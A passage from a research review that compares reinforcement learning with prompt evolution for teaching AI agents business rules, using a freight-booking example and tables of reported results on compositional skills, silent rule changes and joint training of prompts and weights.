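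GRPO can still work when initial success is low, if the reward gives partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* includes a second set of programming tasks, based on a puzzle game about sorting robots. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all the test tasks in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues first rewarded programs for the fraction of tests they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved less than 1% of tasks. It then improved suddenly and eventually solved the whole family.

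The same method failed on a harder family of sorting puzzles, where partial-credit scores rose a little and then levelled off. Ma and Anand also tried two forms of partial credit on their grid programs, without any detectable gain. Partial credit only helps if partly correct attempts lead towards a full solution. In freight they often would, because an agent that gets half marks for filing the declaration has done half of what a hazardous EU order requires.

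### What separates the successes from the failures

The experiments differ in whether the model practised any combinations, how the parts fit together, and whether it ever succeeded during training.

| Task | Combinations in training | How the parts fit together | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing objects | None | Separate modules in one program | 60–70%, from almost none |
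| OMEGA mathematics | None | Often a new strategy | Little improvement |
| Linked mathematics problems | Pairs | One answer feeds the next problem | 69% on triples (4B model) |
| Countdown | Other arrangements | Nested arithmetic | Learned the missing form |
| Grid programs, after single-step training | Available, but almost never solved | Nested functions | At most 1% |

Practice on combinations helps but isn't essential, since the bouncing-object model managed without it. Having the atomic skills isn't enough. Ma and Anand cite several 2025 studies in which reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to combine skills it already had, including one by Yuan and colleagues on nested functions. Their own model had trained on the single functions and still couldn't combine them.

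Ma and Anand suggest that the difference comes from the model's earlier training, which included an enormous amount of ordinary code and many ways to combine modules, but not their grid language. A bouncing-object task also states what to combine, such as gravity and a moving container, while a grid task requires the model to find the right two functions among roughly 14,000 ordered pairs before choosing their inputs.

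This suggests that composition after reinforcement learning works best when the task shows which parts are needed, the parts can work side by side, and the model already knows how to join them. This explanation fits all five rows, but the experiments were not designed to test it, and each used a different task. One of Ma and Anand's smaller experiments supports a related point outside programming. They fine-tuned a model on questions that supposedly needed facts from two passages. The model scored 0.791 on new questions that needed both passages after training on questions of that kind, compared with 0.752 after training on questions that one passage could answer.

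Most freight orders look favourable by this standard. The order states that the goods are hazardous and going to the EU, and a language model has learned that a shipment can need both a ship and paperwork. Orders with conflicting conditions look less favourable, because training on single conditions never rewards an agent for putting safety above speed, a priority that PRECEPT's designer supplied.

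### Creating skills or amplifying them

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but the model from before training catches up when both get hundreds of attempts, the training has probably amplified something the model could already do. Ma and Anand trace the view that training amplifies existing abilities to Yue and colleagues, who found this pattern in 2025.

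Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained models to turn commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into sequences of actions, then tested them on longer commands than any in training. GRPO was unstable from a cold start, so they began with supervised fine-tuning. One version of GRPO rewarded only exact answers, and the other gave partial credit for the right actions and the right structure.

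| Training | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.02% | 20.69% | 23.77% |
| Then GRPO, exact answers | 18.57% | 21.10% | 23.81% |
| Then GRPO, partial credit | 23.85% | 24.21% | 24.39% |

GRPO with partial credit more than doubled first-attempt accuracy but barely raised accuracy when the model had ten attempts. The supervised model could already produce most of the correct answers but often ranked a wrong one higher. On two other benchmarks, the supervised model's mistakes tended to contain fragments common in the training data, and GRPO reduced this tendency. Gains on the paper's other tests of composition were modest, at 0.3 to 6.0 points.

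The same pattern appears in the grid programs, where GRPO's small lead at 64 attempts had disappeared by 512. Peng and colleagues also found signs of it for stated constraints before doing any training of their own. Their two starting models scored over 20% higher on IFEval with 64 attempts than with one, so GRPO had plenty of existing correct behaviour to make more frequent.

The robot-sorting puzzles are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts per task to solving them all. Even if the model could have succeeded once in a million attempts before this training, a success that rare is of no practical use, though it would fit the theory that reinforcement learning only strengthens existing abilities. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a more useful way to reconcile the results. By Ma and Anand's account, they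 found that reinforcement learning adds abilities only when earlier training has left room for improvement and the new tasks are hard but within reach.

The two sides can disagree about the Countdown result because it is compatible with both positions, and Park and colleagues don't take a side. The untrained models could already write expressions of the form that Park and colleagues later removed from training, but they almost never used that form on a puzzle that needed it, even with 512 times the training budget.

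To follow company rules, an agent usually only has to learn when to take each action. It can already make six kinds of booking: by ship, plane or lorry, each with or without a declaration. If it chose among them at random, it would find the right one within 64 attempts more than 99.99% of the time. Under the pass@k test, learning any freight rule would therefore count as mere amplification, even if the agent had known nothing about the rule beforehand. But the company needs the right booking on the first attempt, and amplifying the right choice is enough to achieve that.

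## Experiments in which the rules change after training

An agent that books the right transport on its first attempt can get it wrong the next day if customs changes a rule. How much the change harms the agent's performance depends partly on whether anyone tells the agent about it.

### Announced and silent changes

A rule change is announced if somebody edits the rules that the agent reads. For example, the company replaces "file the declaration before booking" with "file the declaration after booking", and the agent only has to obey the new sentence. If the written rules stay the same but the booking system starts rejecting orders it used to accept, the change is silent. The agent then has to detect that the failures aren't random, identify which rule changed, and find the new one.

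Changes also differ in timing. An abrupt change takes effect all at once, such as a new customs form required from 1 January. In a gradual change, the old behaviour fails more and more often, as when one port after another starts refusing solvent. A recurring change comes and goes, such as a winter ban on lorries over a mountain pass. The experiments below all use a single abrupt change, which favours agents that permanently delete old rules, because no old rule becomes correct again.

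Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, designed a way to separate the cost of silence from the cost of the change itself. They took command-line tasks that an agent had already solved, found an assumption behind the solution, and broke it. If the solution wrote a file to a certain folder, for example, they might make that folder read-only. They then compared success on the original task, on the changed task, and on the changed task with a note that disclosed the change but gave no advice. The share of the loss that disclosure recovers is

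*(disclosed − silent) / (original − silent)*

If a freight agent's success rate fell from 90% to 50% after an unannounced rule change but only to 80% after an announced one, the announcement would have prevented 75% of the loss.

Unannounced changes lowered the average success rate of seven models by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points on three sets of tasks. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on the easiest set. Telling the agents about the changes recovered a substantial part of the loss. The agents had often seen evidence of the change, such as an error message, but failed to identify the cause, and the weaker ones tended to repeat the failed approach. The researchers kept only changes that defeated the original solution, so an ordinary software update would probably lower success rates less.

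Agents also struggle when hidden business-style rules change. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents chose among four actions, such as stronger or weaker responses to a security alert, under a rule they could investigate with test cases. Partway through, without notice, the rule stopped depending on one factor, started depending on another, and reversed the effect of a third. Eight models scored an average of 6.2 points higher when the rule stayed fixed. Part of that gap comes from having to learn a second rule, which might be necessary even if the change were announced. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the changes best, scoring 63.7%, while four of the eight models scored below 14%. Rechecking old cases was not enough, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated more of its earlier tests than Gemini did but identified the changes less accurately. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World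 Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes agents that commit too early to a guess about a hidden rule and fail to revise it after the rule changes.

### PRECEPT before and after a change

Shahmansoori tested how unannounced rule changes affect PRECEPT, which looks up learned rules in a table, and the versions of Reflexion and ExpeL that store lessons as text. Each agent trained about three times on every set of conditions and then restarted. The correct answers stayed the same in the persistence test, but a new hash reassigned them in the drift test, where each agent met every set of conditions four more times. The table gives first-try success in percent.

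| Domain and agent | No change, 1st encounter | After change, 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, PRECEPT | 88.5 | 28.3 | 72.7 | 75.8 | 83.3 |
| Logistics, Reflexion | 58.0 | 40.0 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 43.8 |
| Logistics, ExpeL | 68.5 | 35.7 | 53.3 | 65.8 | 77.1 |
| Integration, PRECEPT | 100.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 48.7 | 60.7 |
| Integration, Reflexion | 31.9 | 11.5 | 19.8 | 16.5 | 19.8 |
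| Integration, ExpeL | 33.3 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 29.7 |

Exact lookup, which helps an agent while the rules hold, hurts it just after they change. In logistics, PRECEPT started below both other agents and 60 points below its own score in the persistence test, because it applied outdated rules. It then improved the most. By the fourth encounter its lead over Reflexion was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but its 6-point lead over ExpeL was well within the margins of error, which were about 30 points for both scores.

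Two of the ten logistics runs are missing from the fourth encounter because of failures in an outside service. Some of the change between the third and fourth encounters, including Reflexion's drop from 64.3% to 43.8%, may therefore come from averaging over a different set of runs.

In integration, PRECEPT led at every encounter but was still far below the 100% it scored in the persistence test. ExpeL scored only 29.7% but came closer to a full recovery, because it scored just 33.3% when the rules did not change.

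PRECEPT's success after retries helps explain its recovery. In logistics, it eventually solved 72.7% of tasks at the first encounter and solved the same share on the first try at the second. In integration, it eventually solved 48.7% at the second encounter and the same share on the first try at the third. Once PRECEPT finds a new answer, it replaces the old answer with it and reuses it. Its recovery therefore depends mostly on how quickly it can find the new answer. This is harder in integration, which has 15 options, than in logistics, which has four.

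Shahmansoori reports that more than 93% of the correct answers changed, which is hard to reconcile with the scores. An agent that always applied its old rules would have been right at most 7% of the time, but PRECEPT started at 28.3% and 37.5%. It might have guessed correctly where it had no stored rule, although the persistence test suggests that it had learned every rule in integration. Alternatively, fewer answers may have changed than reported. Reassigning answers at random would leave about a quarter of them the same with four ports, and about half the same in integration, where only two services are ever correct.

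The averages also combine changed and unchanged rules, so they can't show whether PRECEPT kept the unchanged ones. Shahmansoori states that reinforcement learning would need more than 1,000 episodes of retraining after a change, and that GEPA's prompts would stay out of date indefinitely, but tested neither claim.

### How quickly to delete a rule

PRECEPT counts failures separately for each stored rule. Suppose it has stored a rule to file the declaration first on EU orders, and customs then reverses the sequence. The first failed booking raises the rule's count to one. If the next EU booking also fails, the count reaches two and PRECEPT deletes the rule. A success after the first failure resets the count to zero. PRECEPT removes a deleted rule from the agent's instructions when it next refreshes the prompt.

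Waiting for a second failure protects correct rules from occasional accidents, such as a server timeout. If each use of a rule fails independently with probability f, the average number of uses before k failures in a row is

*(1 − f^k) / ((1 − f) × f^k)*

For a rule that always fails, the number is k. The next table compares three thresholds. The last column assumes a correct rule fails by accident 5% of the time.

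| Failures in a row before deletion | Outdated rule, always fails | Outdated rule, fails half the time | Correct rule, fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 use | 2 uses | 20 uses |
| 2 | 2 uses | 6 uses | 420 uses |
| 3 | 3 uses | 14 uses | about 8,400 uses |

After an abrupt change, raising the deletion threshold from two consecutive failures to three causes one more failed booking but makes false deletions about 20 times rarer. During a gradual change, an outdated rule still works some of the time and each success resets the count, so the same increase more than doubles the time the agent takes to delete the rule.

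Real accidents also tend to cluster. A server outage lasting all afternoon could hit two EU orders in a row and make PRECEPT delete a correct rule. PRECEPT has a separate category for temporary errors such as timeouts, but that helps only if the error message shows that the error is temporary.

The right threshold also depends on what the agent might do without the rule. If the agent deletes the rule about when to file a declaration, it may waste a booking. Deleting the rule that solvent goes by sea may lead it to put solvent on a plane. A company could reasonably let the agent delete the declaration rule by itself but require a person to approve deleting the solvent rule.

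### Rules the agent tests by experiment

PRECEPT learns that a rule is outdated only when a booking fails. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also runs experiments. Each rule has the form "under condition C, action A has result Y". When a result contradicts the agent's prediction, the agent proposes one or more rules to explain it. It can use a rule in planning only after further evidence supports the rule, normally from at least two episodes with different objects. Counterexamples narrow the rule's scope, suspend it or retire it. The model's weights stay frozen.

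The test for silent change uses MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent has 24 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. In each series of 40 episodes, the blue key works for the first 20 and the green key for the rest. A red key matches the door but never works. Two harder versions each add a hidden requirement that stays the same throughout. In one, the box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty. In the other, the agent has to put the key down after unlocking the door and before opening it.

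The next table shows success rates in percent before and after the switch, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. The frozen baseline has no learned rules, and WorldEvolver is an earlier method that stores past events and facts.

| Version | Frozen baseline | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 48.3, then 50.0 | 20.0, then 26.7 | 83.3, then 78.3 |
| Box needs a shut door | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 61.7, then 95.0 |
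| Door needs a second step | 1.7, then 0 | 6.7, then 16.7 | 78.3, then 81.7 |

The baselines scored near zero partly because of the design: the researchers chose hidden requirements that the model wouldn't expect and left little time to discover them. The version with only a key switch is a fairer comparison, and EvoBelief still led the frozen baseline by 28 points after the switch. The researchers used the runs on the two harder versions to develop the method. On new random seeds for those versions, EvoBelief solved 63.3% of episodes before the switch and 75.8% after it.

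Success could rise after the switch because the agent started out knowing none of the rules, and most of what it had learned still applied. Replacing the key rule evidently didn't make it forget how to lift the box. PRECEPT's drift test provides no comparable evidence about unaffected rules.

One run shows the recovery in more detail. The agent used a rule about the blue key in its plans through episode 20, but the rule failed in episodes 21 and 22. Those two failures led the agent to discard its earlier evidence for the rule. It succeeded again in episode 24, partly by experimenting, and confirmed a new rule about the green key in episode 26.

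Without experiments, success on the harder versions fell from 79.2% to 0.4%, because the agent never gathered enough independent evidence to trust the crucial rules. Letting a rule guide plans after a single supporting observation made almost no difference, with 68.3% success against 69.6%. That makes sense when the same action always has the same result, but the finding is weak guidance for a booking system with timeouts. None of these variants kept using refuted rules, so they don't measure how much retiring rules helped.

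Over 240 episodes, EvoBelief spent 1,051 steps on experiments and 886 following plans based on its rules. Experiments would be harder to justify in freight, because shipping solvent by air to check whether the ban still applies is not harmless, as trying a green key is. The researchers suggest risk limits or human approval for costly or irreversible experiments.

These results also say little about evolved prompts. The acting model never reads EvoBelief's rules, because ordinary code applies them and overrides its choices.

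### Updating a policy stored in the weights

Some companies want their agents to follow a policy without reading it each time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that policy documents can run to about 50,000 tokens. They trained models to follow a policy when the prompt contained only its identification code, then tested the models with new rules in the prompt.

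They used two kinds of training, neither of which was reinforcement learning. One was supervised fine-tuning on up to 30,000 worked examples. The other was the same fine-tuning, preceded by training on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it and simulated cases. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-32B on one of the more complex policies, after training on all 30,000 examples.

| Model | Original policy | Policy partly overridden | Policy fully replaced |
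|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reads the policy | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning only | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy training, then fine-tuning | 47% | 25% | 5% |

The untrained model followed a new policy as well as the old one, while the fine-tuned model could no longer follow a changed policy at all. Broader training on the policy helped with partial changes but barely helped when the policy was fully replaced. The fine-tuned models kept their general ability to follow instructions, since their IFEval scores stayed close to the untrained model's 44%. The damage seems specific to the kind of task they were trained on.

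Each result comes from a single run, and success rates alone don't show how many failures came from following the old rule and how many from confusion. Still, the gap between 53% and 0% is too large to attribute to noise. A company that had used a LoRA adapter could at least remove it and put the new policy in the prompt.

*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) tests TriMPI, a method that adds reinforcement learning after continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In the override test, the policy keeps its name but its conditions or tool rules change, and the prompt contains the new version. TriMPI handled these updates better than all the baselines and the versions with parts of the method removed. The way a model learns a policy can therefore leave it more open to updates, though this ranking doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

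### Why some trained models need only new text

The difference probably depends on whether the rules varied during training. Liu and colleagues' models learned to answer according to one fixed policy for each identification code. They could do well without reading any rules, so training did not reward them for checking whether the rules had changed.

In training for instruction following, by contrast, Pyatkin et al. and Peng et al. attached different constraints to different requests, so a model that ignored the written constraints would have earned little reward. Peng et al.'s model also became better at obeying system prompts. If the declaration rule changes, a model that has learned to follow written instructions may need only a sentence stating the new rule.

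An agent trained with a rule in its prompt may not learn to read it. If every training prompt includes "hazardous goods go by sea", the agent can earn full reward by always choosing a ship for solvent and ignoring the sentence. When somebody later changes "sea" to "rail", the agent may go on booking ships. A developer could teach the agent to read the rule by varying it during training, with sea correct in some episodes and rail in others, and grading each booking against the rule stated in that episode. The company would still have to keep the rule in its prompts.

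Singh and colleagues tried a related idea for silent changes. Standard post-training improved their agents on both original and changed tasks but left a large performance gap between the two. Adding changed environments to the training data improved performance on changes the agents had not trained on. Training can therefore teach an agent to cope better with outdated assumptions, even if it can't teach the agent future rules.

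### Relearning after a silent change

If nobody announces the new rule, the developer has to run the learning process again. GEPA then needs new failures for the reflection model to read and new grades for the selection tasks. If those tasks still reward the old rule, GEPA will reject the edit the company needs. The developer also has to score the existing prompts again, because their stored scores reflect the old rule. After that, one clear rejection message might be enough to produce the right edit. But if the old rule appears in several parts of a long prompt, the reflection model might correct one sentence and leave another that contradicts it.

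GRPO has a different problem, which is that the better the agent has learned the old rule, the longer it may take to learn the new one. Suppose training has taught the agent to send solvent by sea 99.9% of the time, and the rule changes to rail. Even if all the remaining attempts go by rail, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will include a rail attempt. The other groups give GRPO no signal, not even to weaken the old habit. An untrained agent that picks rail 10% of the time would give GRPO a signal in more than half of its groups.

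A KL penalty could help a little here if the reference model is from before the agent learned the old rule, since the penalty pulls the agent back towards trying other kinds of transport. The developer could also restart from an earlier version of the model, or first fine-tune the agent on a few correct rail bookings.

Reinforcement learning may better preserve the rules that haven't changed. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning made a model forget its earlier abilities. When the new task was answering science questions, GRPO and a simpler policy-gradient method reached higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning while staying closer to the original model, as measured by KL divergence on that task. This divergence closely predicted forgetting, with an R² of 0.96 according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

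This happens because reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it already produces. Many sets of weights could solve the new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting weights. Supervised fine-tuning instead pulls the model towards somebody else's answers, however different they are from its own. Retraining the freight agent on rail bookings with GRPO might therefore leave it more likely to keep following the declaration rule than fine-tuning it on examples would. But the same tendency to stay close to existing behaviour makes a well-learned habit hard to reverse.

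None of these experiments compares prompt evolution and reinforcement learning under the same rule change, and none continues GRPO training after the rules change. That GEPA would probably recover better, at least when the rejection message is clear, is therefore an inference from how the two methods work.

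## Experiments that train prompts and weights together

A company can use both GEPA and GRPO, because GEPA changes an agent's prompt and GRPO changes its weights. The freight agent could keep "hazardous goods go by sea" in its prompt while training makes it better at noticing that solvent is hazardous and acting on the rule. If specific rules are better kept in the prompt and the skill of applying them is better learned in the weights, training both should work better than training either alone.

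Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, describe this as a division between declarative knowledge in prompts and procedural knowledge in weights. They call it an intuition and did not measure it directly. A joint gain could also have a simpler cause, which is that the prompt gives GRPO successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose the untrained agent sends solvent by sea on 1% of attempts, and a sentence in the prompt raises that to 50%. The share of groups of eight attempts that GRPO can learn from rises from 8% to 99%. The weights might then end up holding the rule as well as the skill. One way to check is to delete the sentence after training and see whether the agent still books a ship.

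### Prompts first, then weights

Ziems and colleagues tested the simplest combination. They optimised a program's prompts with MIPROv2, froze those prompts, and then trained the weights with their version of GRPO for programs that make several model calls. They did not try the reverse order. They used three tasks: HoVer, the privacy task PUPA, and Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Each score is an average over three seeds.

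| Task and model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | MIPROv2, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Banking77, Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| PUPA, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| PUPA, Qwen3 8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| HoVer, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| HoVer, Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
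| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

Combining MIPROv2 and GRPO improved on the starting prompt by 7.1 points, or 11% in relative terms. MIPROv2 alone gained 3.7 points and GRPO alone gained 4.9, so on average the combined gain was slightly less than the sum of the separate gains.

The average combines two opposite patterns on HoVer. With Llama, GRPO gained only 0.7 points from the starting prompt but 4.9 from the optimised one. That fits the simpler explanation, and Ziems and colleagues also suggest that better prompts gave GRPO better attempts to learn from. With Qwen, each method alone gained 9 to 10 points and the combination gained only 11, so the two methods seem to have learned much the same thing. In one HoVer example, the original program searched with a full question, while both optimised versions used short strings of keywords, which suited the search engine better. GRPO put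 this rule in the weights even though "search with keywords" would fit easily in a prompt, so the division between rules in text and skills in weights is evidently not automatic.

PUPA is the only one of these tasks with a constraint like those a company might set, and its results are unclear. The combination scored 2.6 points higher than GRPO alone with Llama and 2.2 points lower with Qwen, but both of the combination's scores have error margins of 4 to 5 points.

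GRPO also needed much more compute. It ran the program 36,000 times and took an average of 18.7 hours on two H100 GPUs, compared with 1.4 hours on one for MIPROv2.

Ziems and colleagues later tuned GRPO on HoVer by treating each complete run as one unit instead of grouping individual calls, switching to a loss function called CISPO, and adjusting the group and batch sizes. With Qwen, this raised recall (the share of the needed documents that the program found) from 71.0 to 75.3 without any prompt optimisation. The new score was 3.8 points above the combination, which had the best HoVer result in the table, so better settings for GRPO mattered more than combining the methods. Optimised prompts might improve the tuned version further, but Ziems and colleagues didn't report that test.

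### Evolving prompts from the same rollouts

In Evolutionary System Prompt Learning, or E-SPL, the attempts that train the weights also supply the evidence for revising the prompts. Each iteration has these steps:

1. Choose three system prompts from the population, favouring those with high or uncertain ratings.
2. Attempt ten problems five times under each prompt, for 150 rollouts.
3. Update the weights, comparing each attempt with the average for the same problem and prompt.
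4. Rank the three prompts and update their ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players from the results of their games.
5. Have a fixed copy of the original model read the best prompt's attempts and propose edits, at most two per problem. The edited prompt joins the population.

Sometimes the model also combines the strengths of several prompts. Raw scores from different iterations aren't comparable because the weights and problems have changed, so TrueSkill uses only the ranking within an iteration.

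Zhang and colleagues tested E-SPL on competition mathematics with DeepSeek-V3.1 and on questions that require a search tool with gpt-oss-120b. These are success rates in percent:

| Training | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 39.3 | 36.5 | |
| Prompts only | 57.3 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Weights only | 56.3 | 50.0 | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| Weights only, same rollouts as E-SPL | | 50.5 | 39.2 | |
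| Prompts, then weights | 58.1 | | | |
| E-SPL | 60.6 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 48.6 |

The fourth row controls for the number of rollouts, because the ordinary GRPO baseline used only a third as many as E-SPL. Tripling the baseline's rollouts added half a point or less, so E-SPL's lead doesn't come from extra attempts. However, E-SPL's extra reflection made each iteration take about 20% longer.

BeyondAIME tests transfer to harder problems, since the training problems came from the easier AIME competition. It is also the only column where the joint gain, 8.6 points, exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 5.8. The result held across three seeds, averaging 44.8%. Most of the other results come from single runs. The search test had only 64 questions, so a lead of 4.4 points there is about three questions.

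E-SPL can miss hidden constraints. Its reflection step compares failed attempts at a problem with successful ones, so it skips any problem on which the attempts all failed or all succeeded. If the agent ships solvent by air on every attempt, they all fail, and E-SPL doesn't learn the rule through either its prompts or its weights, even if each rejection names the rule.

### Alternating GEPA with reinforcement learning

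*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fast-Slow Training, which keeps GEPA's ability to read such failures. It runs GEPA with the current weights, keeps four or eight of the resulting prompts, and trains the weights for six steps before running GEPA again. It groups attempts at the same problem together, even when they use different prompts. Suppose one prompt contains the solvent rule and another doesn't, so all attempts under the first succeed and all under the second fail. E-SPL's weight update would learn nothing from those attempts because it compares them only within each prompt, whereas Fast-Slow Training would compare the successes with the failures.

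The researchers compared training prompts and weights together with reinforcement learning alone. The combined method matched the best score of reinforcement learning in 3.0 times fewer training steps on predicting program output, 1.4 times fewer on mathematics, and 3.0 times fewer on a hard version of HoVer. These figures somewhat overstate its advantage, because it also runs a GEPA search with its own rollouts every six steps. Based on curves fitted to the results, its scores would eventually level off 2.9 to 7.7 points above those of reinforcement learning alone.

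The best evidence that learning was split between the prompts and the weights is that the weights changed less than with reinforcement learning alone. At the same reward, the KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower. The prompts apparently produced some of the improvement that would otherwise have required changes to the weights, but this doesn't show that the prompts held rules and the weights held skills.

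*P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses evolved prompts only during training. While the model trains with GRPO, the method selects problems that it solves at most once in six attempts, and GEPA evolves prompts for them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the successful answers *without* the prompt, so the finished model needs no special prompt. With Qwen3-4B and 5,000 difficult mathematics problems, *P²O* averaged 63.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for GRPO with the same number of rollouts. Giving GRPO 50% more rollouts did not improve its score (54.7%). This supports the view that prompts can help mainly by producing successful answers that reinforcement learning can use.

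P²O might not work well for an arbitrary company rule. To keep training stable, it ignores any token that is more than 100 times less likely without the prompt than with it. If the agent writes "sea" with a probability of 95% when it can read the solvent rule and 0.5% when it can't, training will skip the word the agent needs to learn, unless the agent's preceding reasoning has already made "sea" likely. If the method succeeds, the company will no longer have a sentence it can edit when the rule changes.

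### WHALE: changing the code as well

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates weight training with changes to an agent's harness, the prompts and code around the model. The harness controls how tools present their results, what feedback the model sees and when the agent must stop. For weight training, WHALE samples eight attempts at each task, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to reproduce them, which isn't a policy gradient method. A coding agent then reads the logs and writes new versions of the harness, and WHALE keeps the version that scores best on 256 training tasks. The main schedule alternates 0.6 passes through the training data with six rounds of harness search.

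Kim and colleagues tested small Qwen3.5 models on question answering with a search tool, mathematics with Python, and chess puzzles. Their baselines trained only the weights or only the harness, with budgets matched to WHALE's totals. WHALE beat the better baseline by 7.67 to 10.05 points. It also beat, by 4.15 to 13.00 points, a version that could change only the prompts and weights. That version is based on Fast-Slow Training but uses neither GEPA nor a policy gradient, so it isn't a test of Tiwari and colleagues' method. On the search questions, the prompt-and-we
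ight version did worse than training either the weights or the full harness alone, so adding prompt search to weight training doesn't always help.

An agent sometimes needs more skill before better instructions can help it. In the mathematics experiment, weight training made harness search more effective, the reverse of the Llama HoVer experiment, where better prompts made weight training effective. Harness search alone produced two correct answers in 480 attempts (0.42%) because the model kept running out of space before finishing. Over 46,080 rollouts, the search raised the share of responses with a readable final answer from 0% to 0.63%. After a short round of weight training, harness search raised that share from 0.83% to 4.38% in 4,608 rollouts.

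Small alternating steps also worked better than finishing one kind of training before starting the other:

| Schedule | Search questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All weight training, then all harness search | 43.02% | 15.63% |
| Alternating, 0.6 passes and 6 rounds | 48.34% | 24.79% |
| Alternating, 0.2 passes and 6 rounds | 50.09% | 28.33% |

E-SPL also scored 2.5 points higher on AIME 2025 than prompt evolution followed by GRPO. A likely reason is that the best instructions may change as the model improves, a possibility that *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) also raises. Very short phases can fail too. On mathematics, with 0.2 passes and only two rounds of search, WHALE adopted a harness that had scored well by luck, and training became unstable.

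All these scores are somewhat inflated because Kim and colleagues report each method's best result on the test set. However, five of the search test's seven question collections were absent from training, and WHALE beat both single-component baselines on every one.

### Training a model to write the prompts

Reinforcement learning can also train a separate model to write prompts for an agent whose weights stay frozen. This suits companies that use a commercial model they can't retrain. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer*, presented at ICML 2026, uses GRPO to train a prompt writer for an agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls. The prompt writer raised recall of the needed documents on HoVer by 7.33 points and the answer score on HotpotQA by 10.98 points, but gave little benefit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It gained more from extra rollouts than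 reflective search did. E-SPL's prompts-only baseline had a limit similar to that of reflective search, improving quickly and then levelling off.

Whether the learned rule ends up in the prompt or in the writer's weights depends on how often the writer runs. A writer that produces one prompt for all orders has to include "hazardous goods go by sea" in the text, but one that produces a new prompt for each order can write "book a ship" and keep the rule in its weights. In an extreme version of this, the writer puts the answer itself in the prompt. *GPS* (2025), which writes a prompt for each query, uses a second model to check for this during training.

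Two other systems that write reusable prompts have been compared directly with GEPA. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, from Google Research, trains Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write prompts for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten of another model's attempts and write a prompt that addresses the failures.

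| System and test | Starting prompt | GEPA | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, retail service | 73.9% | 82.6% | 91.3% |
| Google, airline service | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Google, logic puzzles (Web of Lies) | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.1% |
| RLPE, block-stacking plans | 5.2% | 50.8% | 46.6% |
| RLPE, deductive logic, not in training | 48.4% | 65.5% | 53.0–54.4% |

RLPE also beat GEPA on two other collections of puzzles and reasoning problems. The retail and airline tests are the closest to freight, because the agent has to follow a business's rules over several tool calls. Google's writer won those tests by learning from scores alone, without written critiques. However, the lead is less secure than it looks, because the retail percentages fit a test of only 23 tasks, in which case the writer solved 21 and GEPA solved 19.

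RLPE's reported 12,800 rollouts are the number of prompts written. The trainer tried each prompt on ten questions, so the model under instruction made about 128,000 attempts. That much computation would be hard to justify for one company's rules, but it might be worthwhile if the prompt-writing model could then handle new tasks from ten examples each. On the unfamiliar logic test, it achieved a modest gain of 5 to 6 points. GEPA gained 17, though it could search and validate prompts on the new task itself. RLPE's prompts also transferred unevenly between models. They raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 12.3 points on average but slightly lowered the scores of three others.

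RLPE may have learned mostly general advice. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks where extra reasoning helps, and one prompt they print tells the model to avoid guessing, write out every step and verify the answer. Such advice won't help a freight agent learn which goods customs will reject.

### Constraints, combinations and changed rules

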